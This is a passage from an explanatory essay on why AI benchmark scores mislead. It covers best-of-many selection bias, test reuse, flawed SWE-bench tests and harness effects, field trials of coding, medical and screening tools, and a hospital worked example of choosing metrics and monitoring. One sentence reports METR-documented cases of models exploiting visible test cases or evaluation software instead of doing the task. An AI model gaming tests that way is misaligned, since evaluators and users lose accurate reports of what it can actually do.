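Even a well-designed scoring rule gives a misleading result when someone tries many models and reports the best. Each score is the model's true quality plus an error that depends on the particular test cases, and the top scorer is usually a good model whose score was also raised by that error.

Suppose the hospital's vendor tests 20 versions of its screening model on the same 200 sick patients, and each version would find 80% of sick patients in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. If the vendor reported the highest score, it would claim that its model finds about 85% of cases when the model would find 80% at the hospital. The gap is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same patients.

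If the versions differ in quality, the best score is still too high on average, but the version that achieved it remains the best choice. When both quality and error follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a version with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

where *μ* is the average quality, *σ<sub>q</sub>* is the spread in quality and *σ<sub>e</sub>* is the spread of the errors. With a quality spread of 2 points and an error spread of 2.8, the fraction is a third. A version that scored 6 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average.

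The fraction shrinks as the leading models become more alike, so rankings on old benchmarks depend increasingly on luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models' scores had bunched closely together on 29. This had happened to 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

A fresh test set removes the bias, but developers often reuse the old one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that developers run the same benchmarks many times to track training, compare designs and choose which version to release. Each score influences what they try next. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such reuse doesn't always invalidate a result, but it can require a much larger test set to reach the same certainty.

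Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score of each set. The best set will get about 51.6%. But if they reverse every set that scored below 50% and then take the majority answer to each question, the combined answers will score about 60% on those questions and still only about 50% on new ones. A developer who keeps every small change that raises a benchmark score is doing a much milder version of this.

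How much repeated testing distorts results depends on the benchmark. After years of reuse of the original ImageNet test set, models kept their ranking on a new one. Private testing on a public leaderboard is more worrying. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors in their scores, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high.

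### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. If the benchmark has multiple-choice science questions, the developer can train the model on thousands of others in the same style. Unlike training on the test questions, this isn't cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls it training on the test task.

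Differences in training on a test's format make models' scores hard to compare. Suppose two models have learned the answers to 70% of the questions, but the second has not been trained on the format and loses a tenth of its marks by answering in the wrong form. It scores 63%, so the first model appears to have learned more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same training for a test before scoring it. When they did this, much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar computing power disappeared.

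Whether the practice should count depends on what the score is used for. A company that wants a model to answer exactly this kind of question benefits from the training, whoever provides it, but someone who takes the score as a measure of scientific knowledge would be misled. Models can also exploit the test more directly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite cases reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task.

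### Faulty tasks and different harnesses

Errors in a benchmark matter more as models improve. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software problems, and automatic tests check their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

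The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. When the best models solved 30% of the 500 problems, these 82 could account for at most a quarter of the failures. For a model that solves 80%, they could account for most of them. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. A model could score higher only by matching details that the tests wrongly required, which would be easier if it had seen the original solution.

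A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 tasks to be faulty. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside checks of its audits would be useful.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

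Memory matters in long tasks because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a memory feature in Codex, the company's coding tool. Earlier models repeatedly condensed their work into a summary and could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier messages and results.

The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models, because they were all tested with the same harness. The 99.9% score measures the model together with OpenAI's software, which may be what a customer would use. Comparing it with a rival's standard score would credit the model with gains that came from the software. Smaller differences of this kind are common. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points, and that rerunning a test can move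 it by 1 to 3.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Without shared benchmarks, each company would choose its own tasks, data and metric, and outsiders would find its claims even harder to check. A public test lets anyone see when a supposedly reliable model gives more wrong answers than right ones. Outsiders can also find faults in a public test more easily than in a company's private one.

Competition can also direct a field towards a useful problem. Since 1994, researchers have used a contest called CASP to compare methods for predicting the shapes of proteins. It uses protein structures that laboratories have not yet made public, so contestants can't train on the answers. Models by John Jumper and Demis Hassabis far outperformed earlier methods at CASP, so Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the pair's 2024 Nobel Prize as the first for research driven by benchmarks.

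Model rankings also often hold despite flaws in individual benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models shared. Given a model's scores on five benchmarks, their method predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a separate check, predicted scores preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings, allowing a margin of five points.

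Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks would often show that it was tuned to one of them, because its score on that benchmark would be higher than its other results suggest. But this comparison cannot reveal a fault that the benchmarks share, such as giving no credit for abstaining.

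## What happened when high-scoring systems were put to use

A benchmark score describes a model working alone, but users care about what changes when people work with it. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have the system with similar people who don't, or compare the same people before and after they get it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from software development, because developers use platforms that record when they write, submit and release code.

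### Did AI tools make developers faster?

In early 2025 the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so most experts expected them to save developers a lot of time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

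| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were reasonably good at judging time in general. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after the study. A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it.

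The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but they call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each cause properly. They add that developers working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well have saved time.

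In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

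METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

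Some invented numbers show how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 3 minutes on each of 70 tasks and 40 minutes on each of the other 30. The true saving across all 100 tasks is 23.5%. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, which is plausible, but the trial alone doesn't establish it. Surveys give much larger figures. The median respondent to METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026) claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged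 their speed in the first trial.

### From passing tests to released software

In a real software project, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request, before accepting it, even if it passes the automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes, about 90% of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

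The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. OpenAI's audit had found tests that reject correct solutions, so the benchmark can err in both directions.

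The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt. A human developer would normally get the maintainers' comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The latest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and covers later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

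That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. If one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 36 while the comparison group went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be a 1.5-fold increase (1.8/1.2).

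Their main estimate is 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave about 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a productive developer will accumulate more AI-written code anyway, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

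Developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures the value of the additional code.

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The table shows how the company coped.

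| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company put no limit on AI use and had encouraged it for some time, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

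Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

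| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still requires. In their model, output depends on the code that arrives from the previous stage and on human effort, and people can't easily replace one with the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily they can, at 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple), output at one stage is

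$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. But if there were 2.8 times as much code and reviewers could also do 50% more, output would be 80% higher than at the start.

More software releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to discover good ones. The data are consistent with both explanations.

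Their study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and it doesn't measure quality directly. A count of releases would also miss any increase in what each release contains.

### Medical advice, laboratory work and cancer screening

Language models do well on medical exams, but a patient using one has to describe the symptoms and then understand the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Payne and other colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition the patient might have and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

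| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. In the conversations, users often left out important details and sometimes did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. However, the participants were reading about invented cases, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. The models also date from 2024.

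Strong scores on biology benchmarks have raised the concern that language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a virology workflow. Four of the novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%).

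With so few successes, a trial of this size would have failed to find a significant difference about 70% of the time, even if language models had doubled the completion rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

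In breast cancer screening, a trial did find a benefit. Earlier studies on stored images had suggested that AI could read mammograms about as well as radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the rest.

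Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. It reduced readings by 44%, with a similar rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and may have been missed by screening. In the results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

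MASAI tested the AI together with the radiologists and the rule for dividing work between them. Sweden already had a system for recalling and treating women whose images looked suspicious. The result comes from one AI system in one country, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

### Accurate predictions without a clear benefit

Schools in Wisconsin have for years used a statistical model to estimate which pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that staff can help them early. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the model in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of records, and found that it ranked pupils well by risk. To estimate its effect on graduation, they compared pupils whose scores fell just above or below the cut-offs between risk categories. These pupils should be very similar apart from the label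 their school saw.

The labels may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The comparison provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-offs, and it can't show whether schools ignored the labels or gave pupils help that did not work.

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether schools need individual predictions. In Wisconsin, a pupil's risk depended heavily on the school and district, and they argue that the state could target help just as efficiently by choosing schools instead of pupils. Their argument would hold even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and the help worked.

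The state's model ranked pupils well and, unlike the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, it predicted the right event. But knowing who is likely to drop out doesn't tell a school what would prevent it. A school with two counsellors and forty pupils at high risk would still be short of staff if its list were more accurate.

### A collection of failures

Individual field studies can't show how common such disappointments are. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) try to take a broader view in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, which collects 28 cases, nine each from education and healthcare, six from software and four from law. They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic and attribute it to three failures: measuring the wrong thing, measuring too early, and averaging over people whom a system serves unequally.

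Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection cannot be used to estimate how often high-scoring systems fail. They do not explain how they searched for cases, and they describe every one as a system that scored well on a benchmark and failed at what mattered. A successful system like the one in MASAI therefore could not have qualified.

The cases also vary in quality. Some rest on direct measurements, such as the finding that about 40% of code completions from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, contained a known type of security weakness. Others are closer to predictions, such as the claim, based on older research on memory, that AI-written study summaries plausibly harm learning. The table also lists the Epic sepsis model's AUC in its outside test as "high or reasonable", when it was only 0.63.

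The list is still useful for finding things to check, particularly in education. Several of its cases concern students who do better while they have AI, but what matters is what they can do later without it. Most benchmarks can't measure that because they test only the model.

### Which gaps better models can close

Some of these results are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is weak evidence about current coding tools, and METR thinks developers now work faster with AI. The same caution applies to the medical and laboratory trials. But outdated models are a poor explanation for the findings of He and colleagues and Demirer and colleagues, whose data run into 2026. The problem is hard to avoid when outcomes take years to measure. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and reported its main outcome in 2026, so a trial of this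 kind will usually describe an older system than the one on sale when its results are published.

When a test measures the wrong construct, a higher score on it may not help. Models that pass more automatic tests can still write code that maintainers reject. The improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that developers can close this gap by also training and testing models for code quality. But a company that counts only pull requests will still not know whether a better model has made its software more valuable.

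Problems in the interaction between people and models are harder to judge. Suppose users give a medical chatbot enough information in 70% of conversations, the chatbot is right in 95% of those, and users adopt half of its correct suggestions. They will get the right answer about 33% of the time. A chatbot that was always right when it had enough information would raise this only to 35%. One that asked for missing details and explained its advice clearly could raise it much further by improving the other two steps. A more capable model might do this without special training, but only a new trial with real users could confirm that.

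Bottlenecks elsewhere in the work limit what even a perfect model can achieve. AI can take over some of the later stages, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied, although someone then has to check whether the automated reviews are good enough. But it can't make people want more apps or provide counsellors a school can't afford.

The hospital could face a similar limit. Its recalibrated model A finds 170 of the 200 sick patients. If 60% of the patients it calls back attend the follow-up, and early treatment helps half of the sick patients who attend, 51 people will benefit. A better model that found 190 of them would raise this to 57. If the hospital kept model A and got 90% of patients to attend, about 77 would benefit.

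## Choosing a target, loss, metric and benchmark for a given use

The hospital can only notice that attendance matters more than a better model if it starts from the decision. The choices in the specification also depend on the decision. The target, the loss, calibration, the threshold and the metric come next. It makes sense to pick a benchmark, test the model locally and plan how to monitor it only after those are settled.

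### The decision and the target

The decision is which of the 10,000 screened patients staff should call back for a follow-up examination. Patients bear most of the harm from both errors, so the doctors should discuss their 19-to-1 ratio with patients before anyone relies on it. The hospital should also record what happens without a model, because any model has to improve on that.

Coston and colleagues would next ask whether the hospital can turn the decision into a prediction problem, using records that hold both a measure of the outcome and facts that predict it. If it can't, the project should stop.

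The doctors want to know whether a patient has the disease, so the best target is what a follow-up examination would find. Clinic A's diagnosis codes are close to this target because they include 90% of its cases. Clinic B's include about half, but the proposed check of 1,000 patients would only show that the share is between 28% and 72%. A patient at clinic B with a predicted risk of 4% would then have a true risk between 5.6% and 14%, which is above the 5% threshold for calling patients back. But a predicted risk of 2% could mean a true risk anywhere from 2.8% to 7.1%, so the doctors wouldn't know whether to call the patient back. The hospital therefore trains on clinic A's records and on the patients it examined for the check, and leaves out clinic B's other records until it has a better estimate of that clinic's share.

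Another advantage of examination findings is that doctors record them before treatment starts, so unlike in the radiotherapy example, the treatment that follows a prediction can't change that year's labels.

### From the loss to the decision curve

The hospital trains on log loss without cost weights. It would have reason to train differently if the doctors wanted a simple scorecard or if it were planning ambulance routes.

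Next the hospital checks calibration on its own patients. This requires examining some patients with low predicted risk, which is the expensive part. A full check would take 10,000 examinations. A cheaper design takes 3,500, covering the 1,500 patients above the threshold, who would be examined anyway, and a random 2,000 of the other 8,500. If the recalibrated model A misses 30 cases, about seven of them will be in the random sample. The hospital would then estimate that the model misses 30 cases, give or take 20, and finds between 77% and 94% of all cases, which is a wide range.

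The ratio of 19 to 1 puts the threshold at 5%. If some doctors would prefer 32 to 1 and others 9 to 1, their thresholds would be about 3% and 10%, and the hospital can compare the models' net benefit across that whole range. Net benefit is the number of cases found minus the number of needless follow-ups, with each follow-up weighted by its harm relative to that of a missed case.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model A, recalibrated | Call back everyone |
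|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0100 | 0.0121 | 0.0131 | −0.0103 |
| 5% | 0.0079 | 0.0089 | 0.0100 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.0069 | −0.0889 |

The recalibrated model A is best at all three thresholds, so the doctors can choose it before they agree on a ratio. They still have to agree on a threshold, because in this example staff would call back 1,800 patients at 3% but only 500 at 10%.

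Some products have a fixed alarm setting, so users can't move the threshold and can only judge the resulting errors differently. At the 5% setting, model A without recalibration finds 90 cases with 210 needless follow-ups, and model B finds 160 with 1,340. Model B is better if a missed case is worse than this number of needless follow-ups:

$$\frac{1340-210}{160-90} \approx 16$$

The ranking would reverse if the doctors changed their minds slightly and lowered their ratio from 19 to below 16. Benchmark organisers could report the ratio at which the leader changes, or at least publish the counts of each type of error so that users can calculate it.

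### Choosing a benchmark by its purpose

Public benchmarks can reduce the number of models the hospital has to test, but they can't replace this comparison. A shortlist relies mainly on extrapolation, one of the five inferences that Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish. The models' order on the benchmark should resemble their order at the hospital, even if the scores differ. A dataset from several hospitals with different scanners would be better evidence of this than a larger one from a single hospital.

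If the hospital also wanted a language model to write the letters that explain the follow-up, it would need evidence that a benchmark measures how clearly a model explains medical information. Bean and colleagues used their review of 445 benchmarks to write a checklist for assessing whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

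| Recommendation | What designers should do | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State its scope and measure its parts separately | Names reading and reasoning as sources of difficulty but doesn't separate them |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills and for the answer format | Also requires arithmetic, with no calculator built in |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample tasks systematically, check them and vary the wording | Diverse, checked questions, but no reworded versions |
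| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain changes and compare results with the original | All questions are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaked questions and keep some private | No private set; models do worse on similar new questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, with the spread over repeated runs |
| Analyse errors | Check whether failures come from the intended skill | None |
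| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks and metric, and their practical relevance | Compares itself with other mathematics sets but says little about reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They suggest that benchmark designers publish the completed checklist and explain any item they skipped. These recommendations come from the review and from discussion among the reviewers. The reviewers did not test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations better predict performance in real use.

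The checklist is also slow to apply to dozens of benchmarks, and a benchmark's description may not show what its questions cover. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem. The user describes the intended use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then looks for similar questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

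Diddee and colleagues used the tool to look for gaps in coverage. When they searched for questions about writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability in Go. The search method could cause such differences, but a simple keyword search gave the same pattern.

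They also compared how eight models ranked on existing benchmarks and on the questions the tool found. For knowledge of Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test could rank nearly last on questions that asked them to continue a text. Both the questions and their format differed, so this doesn't show which ranking better reflects knowledge.

The hospital should read the questions before it trusts the tool's selection. Ten specialists in language processing rated results on a scale from 0 to 1. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the specialists' ratings averaged 0.58 and the language model's averaged 0.88.

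### Ranking agents by results outside the benchmark

An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as databases. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that leaderboards for agents should consider how well their rankings predict rankings on new tasks. In an industrial maintenance competition they cite, which had 149 teams, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out tasks (13 teams). The second correlation is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 0.45).

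They propose three tests of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the organisers hold back a random part of the benchmark. In the next, they rank agents on some kinds of equipment and test them on another. Success rates can differ greatly between kinds of equipment. In one study that Patel and colleagues describe, the rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors. In the hardest test, the organisers reword the tasks, rename machines or add irrelevant details.

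Their proposed score for an agent *c* is

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

where *Ȳ<sub>c</sub>* is its average benchmark score, *σ<sub>c</sub>* is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and IQR<sub>*c*</sub> is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. Suppose one agent averages 0.80 and ranks first, sixth and eighth in the three tests, while another averages 0.74 and ranks second, third and second. If *α* is 1 and the last term is the same for both, the first agent wins with *β* = 0.02 and the second wins with *β* = 0.03.

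Patel and colleagues have not fixed the weights or tested the score, and they have no data linking it to results in real operations. They say they would consider their position refuted if, for instance, rankings inside and outside the benchmark correlated at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests.

The tests seem more useful than the formula. The formula would not penalize an agent for instability if it came last in every test, and a buyer who already has results from the harder tests could rank the agents by their average score on them.

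### When a benchmark is enough to decide

A benchmark may predict new scores well and still leave a buyer unsure what to do. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a condition for when it settles the decision. A benchmark is complete for a decision if systems with the same recorded evidence always call for the same action. If *E*(*s*) is the evidence about system *s* and *D*(*s*) is the right action, there must be a rule *φ* such that

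$$D(s) = \varphi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Suppose the hospital is considering four models and its benchmark records only whether each one finds at least 80% of cases. The hospital would reject any model that fails and recalibrate any model that passes but is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients.

| Model | Benchmark result | Calibrated at the hospital? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
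| P | Pass | Yes | Use it |
| Q | Pass | No | Recalibrate it first |
| R | Fail | Yes | Reject it |
| S | Fail | No | Reject it |

Models P and Q have the same recorded evidence but require different actions, so the benchmark is incomplete. A calibration check at the hospital would distinguish them, but testing them on more records of the same kind or calculating another statistic from the same results would not. The hospital doesn't need to check R and S, because it would reject them whatever the result.

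Mansouri and Arai also simulated candidates with several hidden properties. The benchmark measured some combinations of these properties, but the decision depended on a different combination. They calculated prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained 94.98% of the true values for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% for the quantity the decision depended on. Calibrating the intervals on the second quantity raised its coverage to 94.42%. The researchers chose how closely the two quantities were related, so the 10.07% figure isn't an estimate of coverage with real benchmarks.

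They then turned to real data, including Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds. The task was to predict one test result from seven others. By their measure, 97.9% of the evidence was mixed, meaning that compounds with the same seven results differed on the eighth. Yet predicting the most common result for each pattern was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds. Exact completeness is a very strict standard because one unusual compound can make a whole group mixed. Mansouri and Arai also give a version that measures expected loss, which is more useful when outcomes are partly random.

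One rule was to predict the eighth test's result only when at least 50 earlier compounds with the same pattern had all given the same result, and to run the test on the rest. This reduced the error rate to 0.027%, but the rule settled only 0.66% of compounds without the test, so nearly all the improvement came from testing the other compounds. The rule was worthwhile only if a test cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. For a collection of materials where the simple predictions were wrong 20.3% of the time, that limit was 20.7%.

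These figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad. Mansouri and Arai also varied the cost of a false positive from a tenth to ten times that of a false negative. A test is worth buying if

$$C_{\text{test}} < \frac{C_{FP}\,\Delta FP + C_{FN}\,\Delta FN}{N_{\text{test}}}$$

where Δ*FP* and Δ*FN* are the numbers of each error it prevents and *N*<sub>test</sub> is the number of cases tested. The hospital could use the same calculation to decide whether a local check is worth its price.

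### Local testing and monitoring

The hospital first runs the chosen model on incoming patients without showing staff the predictions, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model. This reveals missing inputs and unexpected numbers of alerts before they affect anyone. The hospital then uses the 3,500 examinations to measure how well the model works on its own patients.

Once staff use the model, the hospital should expect about 170 cases among 1,500 callbacks, though chance alone could plausibly produce anything from 145 to 195. A count outside that range is a reason to look for a cause before recalibrating the model. The hospital can't tell from the callbacks whether the model has started to miss more patients, so it also examines 500 randomly chosen patients below the threshold each year. It should find about two cases. Finding six would suggest that the model is missing about 100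 patients a year instead of 30.

None of this shows whether patients are better off. To find out, the hospital needs to track attendance and how advanced the disease is when doctors find it, ideally in a cluster randomised trial. Its two clinics would be too few for such a trial, so other hospitals would have to join.

### Objections to the procedure

A company that trains a language model for millions of people can't name a single decision the model will inform, or a single ratio for how bad one kind of error is relative to another. But it can publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each kind of task, so that users can apply their own weights. The hospital that uses the model for letters has a particular decision to make and can follow the procedure from there. Part of the objection remains, because the developer still has to choose how readily the model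 guesses by default.

Local tests are expensive, and a small hospital may not be able to afford 3,500 examinations. For language models, buyers can save money on public benchmarks and spend it on local tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five inexpensive benchmarks could predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 4.55 points. They warn that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, even if its score is predictable. Their method can't predict results on a hospital's private test without earlier results from that test.

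Local results are hard to compare if every hospital defines the disease and selects patients differently. Hospitals can agree on the definition and selection rules and still use their own patients and thresholds, much as the study of the second Epic sepsis model did in four health systems. They could also share the work by pooling their results, provided they check each site separately for large differences.

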